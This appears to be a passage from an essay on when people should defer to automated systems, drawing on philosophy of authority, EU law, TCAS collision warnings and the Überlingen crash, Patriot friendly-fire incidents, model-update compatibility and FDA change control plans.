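Quigley's main objection to pre-emption is that people have to know when it applies. Raz held that an authority has no special claim on people in their own fields of expertise. But people with no expertise can also know that an authority is wrong in a particular case, because they happen to have the right information. Quigley calls this accidental expertise.

Suppose a government has good reasons to restrict travel between districts during a pandemic. A resident who lives beside a boundary has a relative a few streets away, on the other side, who is seriously ill and can't get proper care. The resident has no special knowledge of epidemics. But the government had to draw the boundary somewhere, and its expertise has little bearing on whether the resident should cross it to help.

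Inconsistencies in an authority's own statements can also reveal that its advice is wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised most people not to wear masks, while wanting to save them for medical staff. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, pointed out the inconsistency in *The New York Times* in March 2020, and the agency changed its position in April.

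According to Quigley, cases like these create a problem for pre-emption. To decide whether the authority's instruction binds them in the case at hand, people have to think about the reasons for and against following it, which are the very reasons the instruction is supposed to exclude. Raz allowed people to disobey when a mistake is so clear that they can see it without deliberating. But many instructions are suspicious without being obviously mistaken, and it makes sense to think further about those.

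Quigley proposes replacing exclusion with habit. A habit is an automatic way of acting that people can train and that unusual circumstances can interrupt. Commuters don't choose a route each morning, but they reconsider when they see roadworks ahead. Once something interrupts a habit of deferring, people can consider every reason. If they then find they know too little to reach a conclusion, they can go back to deferring.

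This describes experienced staff quite well, and habits are fast. Quigley points out that drivers react more quickly when they obey traffic laws without deliberating. But stopping to think takes time, and Quigley concedes that sometimes there isn't enough. Emergencies that leave no time to think, such as when a flight attendant gives orders in the minutes after a plane crash, are among the clearest cases for deferring to authority.

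Habit also relies on people noticing that something is unusual. A dispatcher with a good habit of following alerts and one with automation bias will behave identically on most calls, and differ only when something is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people followed flawed advice more often, which suggests that haste may make the good habit look more like the bad one. Quigley acknowledges that any habit of obedience can become too strong. Dispatchers who never meet a false alert in training will learn not to look for one, so a service that relies on habit should include false alerts in its drills.

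### Excluding reconsideration instead of thought

Defenders of exclusion can reply that it does not require people to stop thinking. Hatzistavrou argues that a good rule gives people a reason not to reconsider it, which leaves them free to ask whether it applies or whether something overrides it.

In Hatzistavrou's view, someone can make an exception to a rule, or find that it doesn't apply, without reconsidering it. Reconsidering a rule means asking, with a willingness to change course, whether it is a good one. A diplomat who has given up smoking makes an exception by accepting a dictator's cigar after deciding that refusing might endanger talks over the release of prisoners. If the same diplomat, on holiday, checks whether an unfamiliar substance in a water pipe is harmful, decides that it isn't, and smokes it, the diplomat has found that the rule didn't apply. In neither case has the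 diplomat reconsidered whether not smoking is a good rule.

Following an authority works similarly. A colonel whose general has ordered training in the forest every Thursday can ask whether a severe storm is a good enough reason to cancel this week, but shouldn't weigh their own opinion about the best training against the general's. Likewise, a dispatcher could ask whether the policy covers children, or whether the patient is talking, but the question of whether the software is any good should be left for a scheduled review. Hatzistavrou treats not reconsidering as a default rather than an absolute requirement, and thinks it can be rational to review even a good rule periodically, for example every New Year's Eve.

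This answers part of Quigley's objection, because people are allowed to think about whether a case falls under the rule. But it doesn't save much time. Deciding whether a storm is bad enough to cancel training takes judgment, and a dispatcher who had to make similar decisions about each alert would again be weighing every case.

An organisation can save that time by deciding the exceptions beforehand. Quigley's objection is strongest against the law, because no legislature can work out which citizens should defer on which questions. Writing a deference policy is much easier. An emergency service can limit its policy to adults, certain languages and one version of the software, and it can list a few facts that cancel an alert. The dispatcher then has to recognise those facts but not decide how much they matter.

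Accidental expertise remains a problem, because nobody can list every decisive fact. Suppose an unlisted fact is decisive in 2 of every 1,000 cases. With a closed list, staff can override the system only for listed facts, so the service makes 2 avoidable mistakes. If staff could override the system whenever they felt sure, they might prevent both, but they would also see exceptions that weren't there. If the system is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, false exceptions in just 1% of those would add 9 mistakes. The closed list is better unless staff see false exceptions in fewer than about 0.2% of the cases the system gets right, or the 2 mistakes are much worse than the 9. The service can also add to the list whenever a review finds a fact that should have been on it.

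### Does excluding reasons do any work?

In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Himma (2024) doubts that people ever need exclusionary reasons. Considering an investment offer is itself an act, with reasons for and against it. Ann's tiredness is a strong reason not to consider the offer that evening, so she can turn it down by weighing ordinary reasons. A soldier can likewise treat an order as a reason that only something like a gross injustice could outweigh. Himma concludes that exclusion adds a step to people's reasoning with no obvious advantage.

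This is a strong objection to the claim that rational people must think in terms of exclusion. It is a weaker objection to deference policies, because an emergency service can use Himma's description of Ann to explain its own decision. The service weighs the ordinary reasons for and against letting dispatchers deliberate during a call, such as delay, mistakes and the value of what they might notice. If it concludes that they shouldn't deliberate, they will act as if they had an exclusionary reason.

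The two descriptions have different implications when a dispatcher already knows something that counts against the alert. If reasons only have weights, the dispatcher has to decide whether that fact is strong enough to override the alert, whereas a policy that excludes the fact removes that decision. Exclusion can therefore save time even if it corresponds to no special kind of reason. But the time saved doesn't justify excluding facts that settle the question as soon as the dispatcher notices them.

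### What do people owe to those affected?

A defendant may object that the judge never considered the case, even if the formula gave the right answer. Raz's theory allows for this objection. Hatzistavrou notes that Raz added an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only if people have no overriding reason to decide for themselves. An accurate system could therefore lack authority over decisions that somebody ought to make personally.

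Jovchevski and colleagues objected that strict deference interferes with people's duty to use their own judgment. One reply is that nobody can have a duty to weigh evidence when there is no time to do it. A judge who gets 30 seconds per case can sign an order but can't give the defendant much consideration. Insisting on human judgment in those conditions may produce only the appearance of it, and the defendant would then get neither careful consideration nor the system's more accurate decision.

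The reply works well for the weak form of automation bias, because looking for contrary evidence takes time. It doesn't excuse the strong form, in which people follow the system despite having already seen that evidence. A dispatcher who can hear the patient chatting doesn't need more time to see that the alert is wrong. A policy that requires obedience even then needs another justification, such as the danger that breaking the rule would pose to other people relying on it.

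The reply also fails if the court created the deadline itself by scheduling 30 seconds per defendant. Even when the deadline is real, the people who write the policy can usually examine the system for months beforehand, and reviewers can study its mistakes afterwards. If neither group does this, nobody has exercised judgment at any stage.

The person in charge may also owe people an explanation, which can usually wait until the emergency is over. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who exercise power must be able to explain their decisions, including their use of computational tools, to their political community. Otherwise the community can't tell whether they are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. Seattle's fire department would have trouble meeting this standard, since it used AI on emergency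 calls for years without telling the public.

An organisation that defers to an automated system can always explain its policy by publishing the test results, the error rates, the exceptions and why it prefers the system to unaided staff. But it may not be able to explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. That hardly matters to someone who got an ambulance they didn't need, but it matters a great deal to someone a court has jailed, because the formula may have used another person's criminal record, and the defendant can't correct a mistake that nobody can identify. Opaque systems are therefore easier to defend when organisations use them to send help than when they use them to take away someone's liberty or refuse a request for help.

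European law requires human oversight, but it doesn't require a person to think through every case. The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation. The oversight should be in proportion to the risk and the context. A presumption in favour of following alerts could probably meet these requirements, but a ban on all overrides would be hard to reconcile with them. (The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls.)

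Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can't necessarily avoid this rule by having an employee pass on the system's answer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. So the more closely staff follow a deference policy, the more likely Article 22 is to apply.

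The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards work reasonably well for a loan, because a bank that made a mistake can still lend the money. They would not help a caller whose ambulance came too late because the software wrongly classed the call as non-urgent. For decisions like that, people have to use their judgment beforehand, when they choose the system, set its threshold and write the list of exceptions.

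## Why must pilots obey collision warnings at once?

Airline pilots work under a stricter deference policy than the dispatchers, judges and managers in the earlier examples. Their aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which issues a spoken order to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The crew must carry out the order at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them otherwise.

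### How two aircraft avoid each other

IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) describes the sequence. (IATA is the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic management in Europe.) Every second, each TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude. The unit uses the replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will be closest to its own. The calculation doesn't depend on controllers' instructions to the crews, so it can catch controllers' mistakes.

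The first alert, a traffic advisory, prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond. If the danger continues, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate over a data link so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Resolution advisories never call for a turn. The units recheck every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory until the danger has passed.

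Pilots have five seconds to start the manoeuvre. A level aircraft then needs about three seconds to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft will have climbed or descended about 460 feet by that point. If the pilot spends another ten seconds checking the advisory, that distance falls to about 210 feet.

### What the rule requires

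The British version of the European rule, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to "respond immediately by following the RA, as indicated". (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS.) Pilots may decline only if "doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". They must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

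The exception is narrow in practice. According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over collision warnings. The collision system isn't designed to assess these dangers, and the crew can recognise them instantly. Seeing the other aircraft doesn't exempt the crew from obeying a collision warning, because they may be looking at the wrong one.

A crew that can't fully comply with a warning should still avoid doing the opposite. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) describes two Boeing 737s that were already at their maximum altitude when they received orders to climb. One pilot managed to climb about 100 feet, which helped a little. The other decided that climbing was impossible and descended towards an aircraft that was correctly descending.

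The policy also applies only briefly. Until a resolution advisory sounds, the controller is in charge, and pilots may not manoeuvre because of a traffic advisory alone. Controllers plan several minutes ahead for all the traffic. Drozdowski (2017), in *ATC vertical rate and heading instructions*, describes an Embraer crew that stopped descending after a traffic advisory. The other aircraft was no threat, but the controller had wanted the Embraer to get below a third aircraft and had to order an extra turn to keep those two apart. Once a crew reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict.

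### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under the control of the same Swiss centre. Both had working collision avoidance systems (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders.

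| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
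| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the conflict between the two orders. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, the instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

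The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction but still died in the collision. If the Tupolev had merely stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also found that the rules on TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in the ICAO rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. Even a well-trained crew could therefore not know whether to obey TCAS or the controller. For years, the Swiss air traffic company had also tolerated one controller working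 alone at night while the other rested.

The danger was known before the collision, when EUROCONTROL was already preparing its bulletin. In the bulletin's first incident, which was much like the collision, a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend and TCAS ordered it to climb. The pilot obeyed the controller, while the other aircraft followed its own TCAS order to descend. In another incident, a Boeing 747 passed about 10 metres beneath a DC-10. The 747's pilot had ignored an order to climb because the airline's procedures at the time gave avoiding other aircraft by sight priority over following TCAS.

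### Why obedience depends on the other crew

Game theorists call a situation like this a coordination game, because the best choice for each side depends on what the other side does. Take two aircraft at the same altitude, 25 seconds before closest approach. TCAS orders crew A to climb and crew B to descend. If each crew moves at the standard rate, the vertical distance between them at closest approach will be:

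| | B follows (descends) | B does the opposite (climbs) |
|---|---|---|
| A follows (climbs) | 920 feet | 0 feet |
| A does the opposite (descends) | 0 feet | 920 feet |

The two crews would be just as safe if both disobeyed. Climbing is right for A only because B is about to descend. Even if A's crew had plenty of time, no bias and a perfect view of both aircraft, it would still need to know what B was going to do. A general rule of obedience lets it know. Crews therefore have a reason to defer apart from saving time, avoiding bias and making up for missing information.

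This reason is weaker when other crews are less likely to comply. If B follows its advisories with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, A's expected separation is 920 × p feet if it follows its own advisories and 920 × (1 − p) feet if it does the opposite, so following is better when p is above 50%. Each crew that disobeys lowers p, which makes following less valuable for all other crews, including those it never meets.

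The incidents in EUROCONTROL's bulletin fit this pattern, although EUROCONTROL presumably chose them to make the point. An Airbus A340 and an A319 both followed advisories that conflicted with their controllers' instructions, and passed 1,020 feet apart. In two other incidents, one crew followed its advisory and the other did the opposite of what its own advisory said to do, and the aircraft passed with 100 feet of vertical separation.

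Crews could coordinate by all obeying TCAS or all obeying the controller, but TCAS is the better choice in the last half-minute. It updates every second, while the radar that controllers used in 2002 updated every 4 to 10 seconds, and the altitude on a controller's screen could be wrong by as much as 500 feet when an aircraft was climbing or descending. A controller also has to notice the problem, think of a solution and explain it over a busy radio channel. The A340 and the A319 were talking to different controllers, so no single person could direct both.

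The coordination argument also doesn't apply to every encounter. In 84% of encounters in a year of European radar data, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory. The other crew had no matching order to follow, so the case for obeying depended on the system's speed and accuracy. That case is strong by itself. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that fitting TCAS II cuts an aircraft's risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of more than three, whatever equipment other aircraft carry.

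### How often do pilots comply?

The radar data come from a EUROCONTROL study of more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft transmit their resolution advisories to ground radar stations, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, reported that crews had correctly followed only 38% of advisories eight seconds after they were issued. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the advisory.

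Those figures alarmed the profession. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated them and urged pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory. But the second figure is misleading, because the original method could count a correct response as moving the opposite way. For example, a pilot may be climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when ordered to level off. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute eight seconds after the order.

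*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) therefore adds a second method, which allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its path. The two methods give different results for the same year of flights.

| Response after eight seconds | Original method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
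| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The rise from 38% to 55% comes from a change in measurement and doesn't show that pilots improved. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the original method counts too many opposite responses, but they want data from aircraft recorders to confirm it. IATA now recommends the second method to airlines on its page *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*.

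Compliance is poor even by the more lenient measure, and it is worst for the advisories that matter most, orders to climb or descend. Two-thirds of advisories are orders to level off, which TCAS often issues when the controller has kept the aircraft properly separated but the aircraft are approaching their assigned altitudes quickly. Crews followed over 60% of level-off orders but only about a third of orders to climb or descend. In another 39% of climb or descend cases, they moved in the right direction but too weakly, and in 23% they made no measurable response.

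The radar data, which update only about every four seconds, can't show why pilots responded as they did, and the study did not look into their reasons. One possible explanation is lack of practice, since advisories occurred about once every 6,600 flight hours, or roughly once every eight years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. Some aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre on autopilot while the crew monitors it, which should help if slow or hesitant flying is the problem.

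Do these figures undermine the case for obeying? A cautious crew might think of staying level in case the other crew disobeys. With the distances in the earlier table, that would give 460 feet of separation if the other crew moved in either direction, but none if it also stayed level. Following gives no separation only if the other crew does the opposite. Crews who received orders to climb or descend did nothing in 23% of cases and the opposite in about 3%, so following is much the safer bet. (This assumes that crews behave similarly when both aircraft receive advisories.)

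The effects of disobeying a warning are harder to measure. After an order to climb, aircraft passed an average of 625 feet apart when the crew followed it and 297 feet when the crew did nothing, but the 625-foot average comes from only two close encounters.

### How the rule survived changes to the system

The rule on resolution advisories doesn't specify a software version, so pilots must obey advisories from a new version as promptly as those from the old one. Testing therefore has to happen before the new version reaches the cockpit, and someone has to keep monitoring it afterwards.

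Version 7.0 came into use in the late 1990s. Monitoring showed that some pilots initially moved the wrong way, although most corrected themselves within seconds. One of the version's orders, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", gave no direction. The SIRE+ Project's *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009) recorded about 200 advisories around major European airports over three months, and more than a third were this order. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off". The new version also made the units better at reversing their orders when one crew manoeuvres against them, as the Tupolev's crew had done.

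The later radar study offers some evidence that the new wording works. It assumed that all the aircraft had version 7.1, as European law required, and its second method found only one opposite response to 759 orders to level off. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect, because a pilot who briefly moved the wrong way could have recovered within eight seconds.

ACAS Xa, the intended replacement for TCAS II, is a bigger change. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS Xa, a computer calculates the best advisory for each situation in advance, using a statistical model of how aircraft move, and stores the results in a table that the unit uses in flight. The calculation penalises unnecessary alerts as well as collisions. Standards bodies finished the technical specification in 2018, and ICAO added the system to its manual in 2021.

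ACAS Xa keeps the features that the rule depends on. It uses the same orders and displays as TCAS II and is compatible with older units, so a crew with the new system can still coordinate with a crew that has the old one. But it may issue an advisory at a different moment than an experienced pilot would expect, or not issue one at all. A pilot who had learned to second-guess TCAS II from its usual timing would have to learn the new system's timing.

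Computer simulations can test far more near-collisions than any airline will experience, but their results depend on how the simulated pilots behave. In the standard model, every pilot reacts within five seconds and then manoeuvres at the required rate. The radar data show that many real pilots respond too weakly or not at all, so a simulation using this model will probably make any version of the warning system look safer than it is.

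### What the Patriot crews lacked

Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war also acted quickly on an automated system's output. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is longer than pilots get after a collision warning, and the case for immediate obedience was much weaker. Delay makes a collision warning less useful, but it would have given the Patriot crew better evidence, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

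Mistakes also have very different consequences. An unnecessary collision advisory usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet, and the rule requires pilots to deviate no more than necessary, whereas a missile can't be recalled. The Patriot crew faced a terrible loss if the threat was real, which made accurate classification even more important. But the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

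The safeguard against such errors was a radio system called Identification Friend or Foe, in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded query. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also couldn't query the aircraft with a second, unencrypted set of codes that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded them.

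The Patriot system then treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the target was hostile. By contrast, if another aircraft's transponder fails, TCAS can't detect that aircraft and issues no order, so the controller and the crew must keep the aircraft apart. That can also be dangerous, but the fault doesn't lead to an instruction to attack.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, but the training did not focus on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The fault therefore lay largely in the policy and the equipment.

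Adding more people didn't help when they all made the same error. In April 2003, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and US missiles shot it down, killing the pilot (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the panel called the system a "substantial success" that had apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. However, two of the eleven targets in that count were friendly. SpaceNews reported that the panel blamed excessive autonomy, poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors, and wanted operators to play a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also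 found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", as Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* noted, and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it.

The British recommendations focused on adding the missing safeguards, such as testing every aircraft's identification system by radio after take-off and modifying the Tornado to warn the crew of any failure in that system.

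## What must stay true as the system changes?

A deference policy depends on facts about the system, the cases, the staff and the alternatives, any of which can change after an organisation adopts it. The Patriot crews' policy made sense only if identification was reliable. Anyone who adopts such a policy needs a list of the facts it depends on and a way to find out when one stops being true.

### The continuing conditions

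Most of the conditions on the list follow from the three reasons for deferring. Saving time is a good reason to defer only while delay is harmful and the system performs better than the best feasible alternative. Keeping out bias is a reason to restrict overrides only while overrides do more harm than good. Lack of information about a case is a reason to defer only while the evidence about the system applies to cases of that kind. Because any of these conditions can fail, people must be able to take over.

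| Condition | How it can fail | What follows in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay is still costly | The organisation hires more staff and the queue disappears | Full review is better once a minute's delay does less than 0.6 units of harm |
| The system still beats the best alternative | The system gets worse, or reviewers get faster | Full review is better once the system's accuracy falls below 92%, or once a review takes less than three minutes |
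| Cases are still within scope | Callers or patients differ from those in the tests | Nobody knows how accurate the system is |
| Overrides still do net harm | The system gets worse, or staff get better at spotting its mistakes | Overrides help once the system is wrong in more than about 9% of cases |
| People can still take over | Staff leave or lose their skills | If a full review is right only 91% of the time, it loses 14 units a case instead of 8 |

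In the earlier example, a perceptive person spots half of the system's mistakes but also sees a false exception in 5% of the cases it gets right. If the system's accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, that person's overrides correct 50 mistakes per 1,000 cases and add 45. A ban on overrides that used to reduce mistakes now increases them, even though the staff have not improved at their jobs.

Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. An update usually has a date and a version number, so an organisation can prepare for it. Cases and staff tend to change gradually. Better alternatives are perhaps the easiest to miss, because the system still works as well as before. If a new tool let reviewers finish in two minutes with the same accuracy, full review would lose 5 units a case, while deferring would still lose 6.

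### Why a more accurate version can make results worse

An update should be judged by more than its average accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients.

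Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all about younger patients. The doctor checks those patients carefully and corrects 45 of the mistakes, leaving 5. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but they are all about elderly patients, whom the doctor doesn't check. The number of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 20.

The same update would have helped a doctor who followed every recommendation, cutting wrong decisions from 50 to 20. So this kind of update is most dangerous for policies with exceptions, because people chose the exceptions to fit the old version's mistakes. Following every recommendation can also lead to worse results after an update if the new mistakes do more harm than the old ones.

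Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by having online workers judge whether boxes were defective, with help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the correct answer from a tool, but earned nothing when they did. Accepting every answer from the system would have earned nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn which boxes it got wrong.

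Halfway through the 150 boxes, some workers received a version that was right 85% of the time. If it made no new kinds of mistake, the workers did better than before. If its mistakes moved to different kinds of box, they did worse than they would have done with the old version, because they had to learn a new set of weaknesses. These workers saw the result after every box, so relearning would probably take longer in a job where people rarely find out whether the system was right.

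To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

They calculated it for simple models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. They trained each original model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements were better at telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones, but the compatibility scores were only 40–76%. (Few commercial updates start from a model trained on 200 examples, so their scores should usually be higher.)

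The compatibility score sets a lower limit on the new version's accuracy. If the old version was right 94% of the time and the score is 97%, the new one must be right in at least 0.94 × 0.97, or 91.2%, of the same cases. That is just below the 92% at which deferring breaks even. The new version may well do better by correcting some old mistakes, but the old track record can't show that it does.

An organisation can also compare the two versions without knowing the right answers, by running both on current cases and counting how often they disagree. The new version's error rate can exceed the old one's by no more than the rate of disagreement. If the old version is still wrong in 6% of cases and the two disagree in 1.5%, the new one is wrong in at most 7.5%, and deferring is still better than full review. If they disagree more often, reviewers can check only the cases where they disagree,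 which at a 2% rate means 200 cases out of 10,000.

Developers can reduce the problem during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new mistakes:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible with the old one. In the tests, increasing compatibility up to a point reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could reduce it considerably.

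Some developers now check for new weaknesses before they release an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers also compared the two versions in separate groups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse. A check like this would reveal the problem with elderly patients if the groups were divided by age.

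### Approving changes in advance

Fibresolve's developer did not need new permission for the update, because it followed a plan that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised along with the original product. Manufacturers normally have to apply to the FDA before they make a significant change to a medical device, but with an authorised plan they can make the changes it lists without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current rules for these plans.

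Two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain what a plan should contain:

- A description of the changes, which must be specific, limited and verifiable. It also covers how often updates may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every site gets the same ones.
- A protocol for making each change. This covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the pass marks, as well as how the manufacturer will monitor the new version and when it will go back to the old one.
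- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including bias, for each change alone and for all of them together.

Changes must stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer could retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but could not use the plan to add a new kind of prediction. A tool for examining skin lesions could start working with more smartphones if their cameras were good enough. Adding thermal imaging or offering the tool directly to patients would require a new application.

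In a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials discussed another example, software that highlights possible cancers on images. The plan allowed the manufacturer to make the software faster as long as its accuracy stayed above set levels. A version that was 20% faster and equally accurate would not need a new application. Using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug would need one, because the plan didn't include that change.

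The previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives more detail on failed tests. If a change misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change. The tests should also compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each version could be one percentage point less accurate than the last, a system that started at 94% could pass five tests in a row and end up at 89%.

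The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to Brown and Szewczyk, a device may become "adulterated" or "misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell, if its manufacturer departs from the plan.

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the agency authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. About a quarter of those 43 plans reported no arrangements for notifying users of changes. That is a serious gap for a hospital with a deference policy, because the hospital has to know that the version has changed before it can decide whether its policy still makes sense.

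Other regulators are taking a similar approach. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider specified in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law leaves open how detailed those specifications must be. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how other countries could adopt such plans. The FDA (2026) has since asked for public comment on regulating devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market.

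### When the cases change

A system can also get worse without an update. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used Epic system that warned staff when patients might have sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the system was giving spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* the same year that the share of patients who set off these alerts more than doubled across 24 American hospitals after COVID-19 arrived.

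Hospitals had cancelled many routine operations and were treating a new disease that shares several signs with sepsis. A policy of treating every patient who triggered an alert would have led doctors to treat far more people just when evidence from before the pandemic was no longer reliable.

An organisation can notice a rise in the number of alerts without knowing which alerts were right. It can also track callers' ages and languages, or how often information is missing. These figures are useful warnings but poor evidence of error. A real rise in sepsis cases would also produce more alerts, and a system that replaced 50 true alerts with 50 false ones would leave the total unchanged.

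### When staff can no longer take over

People's trust in a system can grow until they stop using a policy's exceptions. Suppose dispatchers must follow alerts unless they hear the patient talking. After months of good alerts, some dispatchers may stop listening for the patient. If they cancelled 3% of alerts for this reason in January and 1% in June, with a similar mix of calls, they are probably treating a presumption in favor of the alerts as nearly a binding rule.

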